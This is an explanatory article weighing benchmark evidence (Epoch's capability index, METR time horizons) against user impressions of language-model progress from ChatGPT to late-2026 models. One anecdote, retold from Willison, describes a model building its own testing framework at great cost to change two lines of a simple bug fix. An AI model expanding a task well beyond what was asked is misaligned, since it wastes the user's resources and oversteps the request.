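# How Much Language Models Have Improved Since 2022, Judged by Benchmarks and by User Experience

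## The models released since 2022 and the disagreement about them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. Such programs had existed for several years when the American company OpenAI released one as a public chat service, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. By August 2026 a billion people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI and its main rivals, Anthropic and Google, were by then releasing new models every few months. People who follow these releases closely disagree about how much the models have improved. Test scores have risen steeply, but many users find each new model much like the last, and some critics have argued since 2024 that the rapid gains ended with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

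### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the program over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next word. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. In its March 2023 announcement of GPT-4, OpenAI said that such a model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model to answer them.

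The second stage of ChatGPT's training relied on human judgement, through a method that OpenAI (2022) called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer by estimating what the trainers would have thought of it. The chat model then produced many answers, the reward model scored them, and each round of training made high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is the general term for training in which a program makes attempts and a score determines which kinds of attempt become more frequent.

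The model inside the first ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT was free, handled only text, and could not search the web or open files. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", a fault called hallucination. OpenAI also warned that it might fail a question and then get it right after a slight change of wording.

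GPT-4 was about ten times larger, according to *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI. It passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between the two "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appeared only when a task was complex enough. An article in The Conversation at the time judged GPT-4 notable but not groundbreaking.

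With GPT-4, free and paying users began to use different models. ChatGPT offered GPT-4 only to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT-4 Significantly Improves AI ChatBot* (2023) and had a cap on their use. Everyone else stayed on GPT-3.5 unless they went to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which offered GPT-4 for free. Over the following year and a half, OpenAI added web search, file uploads, image generation, speech and the ability to run code, so the product changed a good deal even in months when the model changed little.

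### The claim of diminishing returns

The sceptical position dates from the spring of 2024, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wrote *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He was answering a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind that figure had measured how fast the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, not how fast capabilities were growing.

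For evidence on capability itself, Marcus turned to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known at the time was MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Scores on it had risen sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but had changed little in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest version. Marcus recognized that a benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they all score close to the maximum of 100%, which researchers call saturation. So he tried Connections, a New York Times word puzzle at which the models were still much worse than a bright human player, and found a similar pattern, with a big gain at GPT-4 and a modest one after it.

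Marcus added that several rival models had caught up with GPT-4 but none was decisively ahead, and that models still invented facts and made the stupid errors he had complained about in 2022. He called his MMLU plot tentative evidence, but his overall conclusion was firmer: "The wall that I once warned about, in 2022, may finally be approaching."

That November, similar doubts surfaced inside the companies, which had been counting on scaling, or pretraining ever larger models on ever more text. Understanding AI collected reports from The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than its engineers expected, and that Google and Anthropic were also having trouble.

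### Reasoning models and agents

By then OpenAI had introduced a second approach. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, which is a model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. The training again used reinforcement learning, but a computer can check the answers to mathematics and programming problems, so the score does not have to come from human preferences. Over many attempts, the model learns to produce more of the kinds of working that lead to correct answers, such as trying a different method or going back over a mistake. OpenAI (2024) reported that a reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, the company's general chat model at the time.

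An ordinary user might not have noticed any of this. OpenAI released o1-preview to paying customers first, with a limit of 30 messages a week, and the model could not browse the web or accept files. OpenAI advised that GPT-4o would be more capable in many common cases for the time being. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people who compared the models' answers preferred o1-preview's for coding, data analysis and mathematics, and GPT-4o's for personal writing.

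Agents came into wide use in 2025, above all for programming. Whereas a chat model gives its answer and stops, an agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, the software around it runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write the next command. The surrounding software, which also supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions, is called a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in the first half of 2025, are harnesses for writing and repairing software. Programming suited agents because they can see whether the code passes its tests.

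Such products for non-programmers became prominent later. In May 2026, Google introduced Gemini Spark, which it described as a change from an assistant that answers questions to one that works on the user's behalf (Google, 2026). Its early uses included managing local files and carrying out multi-step projects.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, twenty-nine months after GPT-4, and expectations had grown with the delay. Marcus, in *GPT-5*, recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the launch with a still from a *Star Wars* film, which drew almost six million views. At a press briefing, Altman said that using the model felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" and called it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at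 most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that decides which of the two handles each request. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to Quartz's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 with 'PhD-level' intelligence and aggressive pricing*, and all of them were to get the new system. It was the first reasoning model available to users who did not pay.

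The launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists misleading performance graphs, usage limits, a malfunctioning router, and the sudden withdrawal of older models that many people relied on. Users shared a map of the United States on which GPT-5 had labelled states "Krizona" and "New Jefst", an example from *GPT-5 failed the hype test*. Others found its manner cold, and more than 4,000 people signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o. OpenAI brought the older model back, and Altman admitted that the company had botched the release. An AI researcher quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) expected the model to be better than its predecessors but still called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting".

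Much of the press took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress might be slowing. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher writing in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, thought the router might be an admission that language models could not get much better. Marcus, who had expected something like this for years, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in an essay. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed* quotes him calling it "the latest incremental advance". In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus wrote that his essay had over 163,000 views, cited CNN and Futurism as examples of a turn in the coverage, and noted with satisfaction that The New Yorker had taken his side.

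Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, gave the fullest account of why progress might have slowed. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he asked whether present AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were such large advances because each had much more pretraining than the model before. Some time after GPT-4, additional pretraining began to yield less, and the companies turned to post-training, which Newport compared to tuning a car they had already built. He said this raised scores on particular benchmarks but did not produce the broad leaps in practical ability that people had come to expect. Newport still saw good uses for the tools, notably programming and search. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 a lot more useful than those of 2024.

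Garrison Lovely, a journalist who publishes the newsletter Obsolete, answered the coverage within weeks. His article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that the press was "not comparing like with like". People had first used GPT-4 after much older technology. GPT-3 had come out 34 months before it, and even ChatGPT had launched on a model nearly a year old. By 2025 rival companies were releasing something better almost every month, so people compared GPT-5 with competitors a few months old and saw a small improvement. If OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to the much stronger reasoning model it announced the previous December, the name might have seemed earned. Lovely added that saturated benchmarks cannot show a second leap, and that the largest recent gains were in mathematics and programming, where outsiders could hardly see them.

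Lovely conceded that GPT-5 might represent "a relative slowdown" and that there were real questions about how well benchmarks capture performance in the world. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and part of Lovely's worry was that governments would relax because of a bungled product release.

### The models of autumn 2026

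Marcus was judging the models of early 2024, and Newport and Lovely were judging those of August 2025. Models have since helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and worked for days at a stretch on engineering projects. They have also reached 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Three model families lead as of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). It operates other software directly. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court. Google added Gemini 4 Argon to its Gemini app in October. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, reports that people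 who do not write code were promised better prose with fewer clichés, help with managing tasks, and links to over 40 apps. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which can direct hundreds of subordinate agents on a single job, or even more than a thousand, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For most everyday work, Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published the same month, similarly presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work.

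All three of these leading models reached the public through paid plans. In August 2025 everyone had GPT-5, but free users later lost access to the same default. Somatirtha, citing Wired, reports in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* that OpenAI moved them to GPT-5.2 Instant and stopped automatically passing their harder questions to a reasoning model. In April 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.5 to paying customers, and then gave everyone a variant, GPT-5.5 Instant, as NDTV reported in May. Since August 2026 free users have had GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats, a button that requests more reasoning, and limits on files and images. Subscribers received GPT-5.6 Sol in the same update.

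People who pay for the best model disagree too. When GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in November 2026 with record scores, some early users complained that it got stuck in loops, abandoned tasks before finishing them and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. One said that a software project ran worse after days of attempted improvements. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) noted that others praised the model for finding problems that other models had missed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before the launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed, and acknowledged that it still had work to do on creative taste and ease of use.

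## What "incremental" and "transformative" can mean

Marcus called GPT-5 incremental, and Brockman called GPT-6 Astra a generational leap. Both were making a comparison, but neither phrase specifies what is being compared with what. Anyone who calls progress incremental or transformative has to settle four questions:

- Is the change the step from the previous best model to the new one, or the total over several years?
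- Does the model do the same things better, or has it become good enough for a use that was impractical before?
- Has the model changed, or the product that people use, or the economy?
- Does the change appear on the tasks that people ordinarily have, or only on the hardest ones?

Someone can answer "small" to one of these questions and "large" to another without contradiction.

### One release or the total over years

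Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how long each leading model stayed ahead. The ECI is a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, and their median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of these figures: that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and that competition has since become so fierce that the jumps come faster but are smaller.

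Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it rises about 1.9 points in the seven weeks that typically separate one change of leader from the next. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's o3 is 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5, or roughly 1.6 points either way. If two successive leaders both have that margin and their errors are independent, the margin on the difference between them is √2 times as large, a little over 2 points. A typical change of leader is therefore too small to distinguish reliably from no change at all. For example, Epoch's figures put GPT-5.5 Pro just above Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, but the order had reversed by September.

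The total gain of 12.5 points is far outside any such margin. It built up over seven changes of lead between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each by 0.3 to 3.2 points. GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than GPT-3.5, although Epoch's estimates for such early models are rough. Someone who tried every new leader would have seen seven minor upgrades, while someone who went straight from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 would have seen a gain about as large as the one that impressed people in March 2023. This comparison assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of improvement in both periods, which some critics deny.

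GPT-5 was a small improvement on the previous leader and a large one on GPT-4. It scored 2.5 points above o3-pro, the previous leader, which was two months old, and 24 points above GPT-4. Epoch AI also compared the generations by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's.

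The number of lead changes also depends on how companies divide improvements into releases. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines a company with a much stronger model than its competitors. Releasing the model all at once would produce one lead change, while spreading the same improvement over a hundred releases would produce a hundred and make progress look explosive.

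A model can also hold the lead for a long time when progress is slow. GPT-4 led for a year, and GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.4 points higher than the original when it took the lead in April 2024. Marcus wrote about diminishing returns that same month, and Epoch AI's figures support his claim for the thirteen months he was looking at. But over the next twelve months, the top score rose by 19 points.

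### Better at the same things or good enough for new ones

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes good enough for a particular use. Below the threshold, gains change little in practice because the model still fails too often to be worth using. Near it, a small gain can attract many users. Beyond it, gains matter less for that use. Steady progress may therefore feel to users like a sudden change, with long periods of little change before and after it.

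The original GPT-3, released in May 2020, could barely follow instructions, according to Obsolete. Users who wanted a translation, for example, got better results by typing a few translated sentences and letting the model continue the pattern. OpenAI then trained versions that did what a request asked, including InstructGPT in January 2022 and the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT. Lovely regards this change as the threshold that made ChatGPT possible. He expected models to cross such thresholds less often as they improve, because less territory is left unexplored, and what remains is "almost by definition, less transformative".

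Programming soon provided a counterexample. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an inflection point. He writes that the models became "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", and that much harder coding problems suddenly became feasible. Willison dates both models to November 2025, although GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) reports having stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. These are two programmers' impressions, and they are not fully independent, since Fowler quotes Willison. But Fowler reports a change in behaviour as well as an opinion.

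Opus 4.5 did not stand out on the index when it was released. It scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5 three and a half months earlier, and 3 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the week before. A model can evidently cross an important threshold without setting a record for general ability.

Part of the reason may be that long tasks magnify small differences. Lewis points out that if a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p* to the power *n*. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. The effect is weaker for real agents, because they can notice a failed test and try again. Still, a few percentage points of accuracy per step may separate an agent that needs constant correction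 from one that a programmer can leave to work unsupervised.

Thresholds differ by use. An autopilot is useless until it almost never makes a mistake, as Lewis points out, whereas a system that only occasionally makes a scientific breakthrough might already be transformative. This makes thresholds much easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes two past thresholds. The "ChatGPT moment" came when AI could hold a reasonably coherent conversation on almost any topic, and the "Claude Code moment" came when it could make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task. The article guesses that the next will come when AI can operate ordinary computer programs quickly and reliably, but does not specify how quickly or how reliably.

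### The model, the product and the economy

Even people who agree that coding agents were a great advance disagree about what improved. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus, the best-known sceptic, says that Claude Code is that advance, but he credits its harness, the software around the model. At the centre of the harness he found a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which is conventional programming that early AI researchers would have recognized. He calls the combination of such rules with a language model neurosymbolic AI, and denies that scaling made Claude Code better.

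The timing counts partly against this explanation. Anthropic released Claude Code in the first half of 2025, but Fowler dates the turning point to November, when a new model became available in it. Lewis suggests instead that earlier models such as o3 may already have been good enough, and that tools and working habits may have taken some months to catch up. Testing an older model in the newer harness, and the newer model in an older harness, would help separate these explanations.

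A product can also fall behind the best model. GPT-5.5 Instant, the variant that free users had from May 2026, scored 143.6 on the index, according to Epoch AI, while the full GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year of progress. The Instant model scored about as well as the best models of early 2025 and below GPT-5, which had scored 150 in August 2025. The comparison with GPT-5 probably exaggerates what free users lost, because Epoch tested it at a high reasoning setting that many of their questions would not have received. Even so, free users could truthfully have reported little or no improvement in a year when the best models improved a great deal. The next model they received, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores 156.2.

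Change in the economy is slower still. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their general account of AI on this point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate advances in methods, such as a better model, from the products that apply those methods, from people's adoption of the products, and from diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through an economy as organizations rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out for steam. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with the economy taking decades to change even if methods improve very rapidly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

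Lewis looks at the effect on a single field, a level between laboratory results and the whole economy. He considers coding agents at least "small-t" transformative for software engineering, and reports that a few engineers have told him they no longer code by hand. The time-horizon figures were following their earlier trend when this change happened, and effects on employment in general remain hard to find.

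### Ordinary tasks and the hardest ones

The same two generations of models can look close together or far apart, depending on the difficulty of the test. In Obsolete's comparisons, GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. On HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, the score rose from 67% to 93%. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. A person whose questions resemble those of MMLU therefore had much less to gain by 2025 than a person who maintains software.

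In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from further improvement in areas where models already help a good deal. More ability may even get in the way. Raffel retells Willison's story of asking Claude Fable to fix a simple user interface bug. The model used a great deal of time and computing to build its own framework for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. A single anecdote can't establish that, but it illustrates how a task can be too easy to benefit from a stronger model.

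A note by the eminent computer scientist Donald Knuth, which Willison (2026) quoted in March, is at the other extreme. Knuth had been working on an open mathematical problem for several weeks when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks earlier, had solved it. He called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Few people have an unsolved problem like this to test a new model on.

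### How much change is enough

Marcus's articles imply that a new model is a major advance only if it plainly beats everything else available, as GPT-4 did. In 2024 he complained that no rival had clearly passed GPT-4, and in 2025 he objected that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before. Marcus was partly concerned with what OpenAI was worth, and this standard is a reasonable way to judge whether one company has a technical lead, but it is a poor way to judge the whole field because if several companies advance together, none of them will ever meet it.

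Marcus also applies a standard that does not depend on competitors. He allowed that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative improvement, but said that it still hallucinated and failed in the same qualitative ways as earlier models in chess, reasoning and vision. On this view, a model has improved only incrementally if it makes the same kinds of mistakes less often but has not stopped making them. However, a model can cross a threshold by making fewer mistakes of the same kind.

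Holden Karnofsky set a far higher bar for the word "transformative" when he was choosing priorities for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

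- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its total wages.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as a technology of surveillance or warfare.

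The short definition requires an actual transition in the world, but the detailed definition's test about jobs depends only on what AI can do, so a system could pass it before any employer had used it. Epoch AI's finding that people at work mostly use AI for only part of a task does not show that the systems fail this test, since people may use a tool for less than it can do. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, but neither strictly implies the other.

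Muehlhauser later complained, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that many readers underestimated the scale Karnofsky had in mind. He charted six measures of human power and well-being through recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that consultants were already describing AI as transforming business, and that others compared its future impact to electricity's, but places these effects far below Karnofsky's threshold. The end of coding by hand is transformative in Lewis's sense, but it would also fall far short of that threshold.

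### Which claims conflict

Many of the opposing statements about AI progress turn out to be compatible once each has a definite meaning.

| Claim of small change | Claim of large change | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Each new leader barely beats the last one. | The best models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4. | Yes. Seven weeks bring about 2 index points, and the 39 months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 brought 36. |
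| No company is decisively ahead. | The best models have improved faster since late 2024 than before. | Yes, if rival companies advance at a similar pace. |
| A new model answers everyday questions much as the old one did. | New models solve problems on which experts were stuck. | Yes, because easy questions leave little room for improvement. |
| AI has not caused another industrial revolution. | AI has transformed programming. | Yes. The second claim is about one occupation. |
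| Models have hardly improved since GPT-4. | The top index score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. | Only if scores can rise without a matching rise in ability. |

The disagreement in the last row is about facts. It includes Newport's argument, made in August 2025, that training after GPT-4 mainly raised benchmark scores. Coding agents succeeded later that year, which shows that at least some of the gains were practical. This does not refute his argument, because he had already named programming as one of the things the tools did well, and an improvement confined to programming and mathematics would fit his account. To refute it, people who think progress has been large would need evidence that the models have improved broadly, on work that their developers did not specifically train them for.

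## What capability indexes and time horizons show

No single test has been taken by every leading model since ChatGPT, because questions easy enough to separate the models of 2022 are far too easy for those of 2026. To measure broad improvement, researchers have instead built scales that combine many tests of different difficulty. The two most prominent are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizons of METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems.

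### Why one benchmark is not enough

MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Marcus used in 2024, no longer separates the best models. According to Understanding AI, they have all scored between 88% and 93% since that year, a range so narrow that chance could explain the differences. The same is true of HumanEval, on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99%. When Epoch AI tried to compare GPT-3 with GPT-5, it found that models released before GPT-5 were already scoring close to the maximum on most of the benchmarks where GPT-3 had an appreciable score.

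Newer tests have the opposite fault of being too hard to compare older models. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025. The best model at the time scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%. The low starting point was deliberate. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, the exam excluded questions that the best models of the day could answer. Such a test can track progress in 2025 and 2026, but it cannot show how far GPT-4 surpassed GPT-3.5, since both would presumably score close to zero.

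### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

Models from consecutive periods have usually been tested on some of the same benchmarks. GPT-4 was tested on benchmarks that had also been used for GPT-3.5, and later models were tested on benchmarks that had been used for GPT-4. These shared benchmarks link models that were never tested on the same questions.

To use the chain, Epoch AI borrows from item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

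score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 scores 50%, one with 140 scores 73%, one with 150 scores 88%, and one with 160 scores 95%. The gain from each ten-point step in capability shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the step from 150 to 160 would raise the score from 27% to 50%. Most of the index's information about strong models therefore comes from hard benchmarks, and most of that about weak models from easy ones.

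Epoch AI collects the actual scores and uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together predict them most closely. The scores alone do not determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore chooses two values to set the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 for GPT-5. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models and does not correspond to anything outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a trade-off in which having no tie to an outside quantity lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

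A new test result can also change the estimated scores of models that were not run on that test. In a release of the index that ran to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In the data of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was at 153.1 and GPT-5.2 was at 153.3, so their order had reversed although neither model had changed. Differences should be calculated only between scores from the same release.

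### How METR measures a time horizon

METR bases its scale on how long people take to do the same work. A horizon can be set at any success rate, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons for 50% and 80%. Time Horizon 1.1, the task set in use until late 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Typical tasks are to write a particular function or to train a program that sorts data into categories. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

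METR times the tasks by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. Around four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, usually because too few people succeeded, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

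These professionals start each task without knowing the project, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone already familiar with the project would usually be quicker.

The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results. METR gives the formula as

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

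where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that the computer estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. A user who needs the work to succeed four times out of five would thus get a very different idea of the model from one who can tolerate failure half the time.

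A model can succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

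### From GPT-3.5 to the latest models

The index scores in the table come from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. The time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026. METR corrected its fitting procedure in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Ranges in brackets show statistical uncertainty.

| Model | Version or release date | Index score | 50% time horizon |
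|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113.0 (105.1–117.6) | not estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 126.0 (120.9–127.4) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | 1 h (32 min–1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (set by choice) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
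| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | not estimated |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | not estimated |

On both scales, GPT-4 Turbo was no better than the GPT-4 released eight months earlier, so Marcus's 2024 complaint holds for METR's programming tasks as well as for MMLU. The 2025 models scored far higher, and none of their uncertainty ranges comes near GPT-4's.

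The starting point is much less certain. METR did not test GPT-3.5 on the new tasks because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. On the index, GPT-3.5's score depends on the version. The June 2023 version scores 113.0, about 13 points below GPT-4, and the November 2023 version scores 118.2, about 8 points below. In the older index release, which still includes the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022, the gap is 7 points. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was therefore between 7 and 13 points. The 12.5-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 is at least comparable and may well be larger.

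Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index in November 2026. In the 11 November issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Extending the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to models up to June gives a prediction of about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range. This comparison could be off by a point or two because it uses two different releases of the index.

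### Three generations of GPT

Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For each step, it picked benchmarks that researchers cited widely at the time and on which the older model did poorly. Scores rose dramatically in both cases. This method can show that GPT-5 was a major advance on GPT-4, but it cannot show which step was larger, because the benchmarks differ and were chosen to leave plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI also measured gains in percentage points, and acknowledged that going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%.

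Time horizons allow a more even comparison. They grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, over 34 months, and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over 29 months. That is one doubling every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second, so the pace hardly changed. People who saw GPT-5 as a break with the earlier rate of progress would have to explain why the break does not appear in METR's results.

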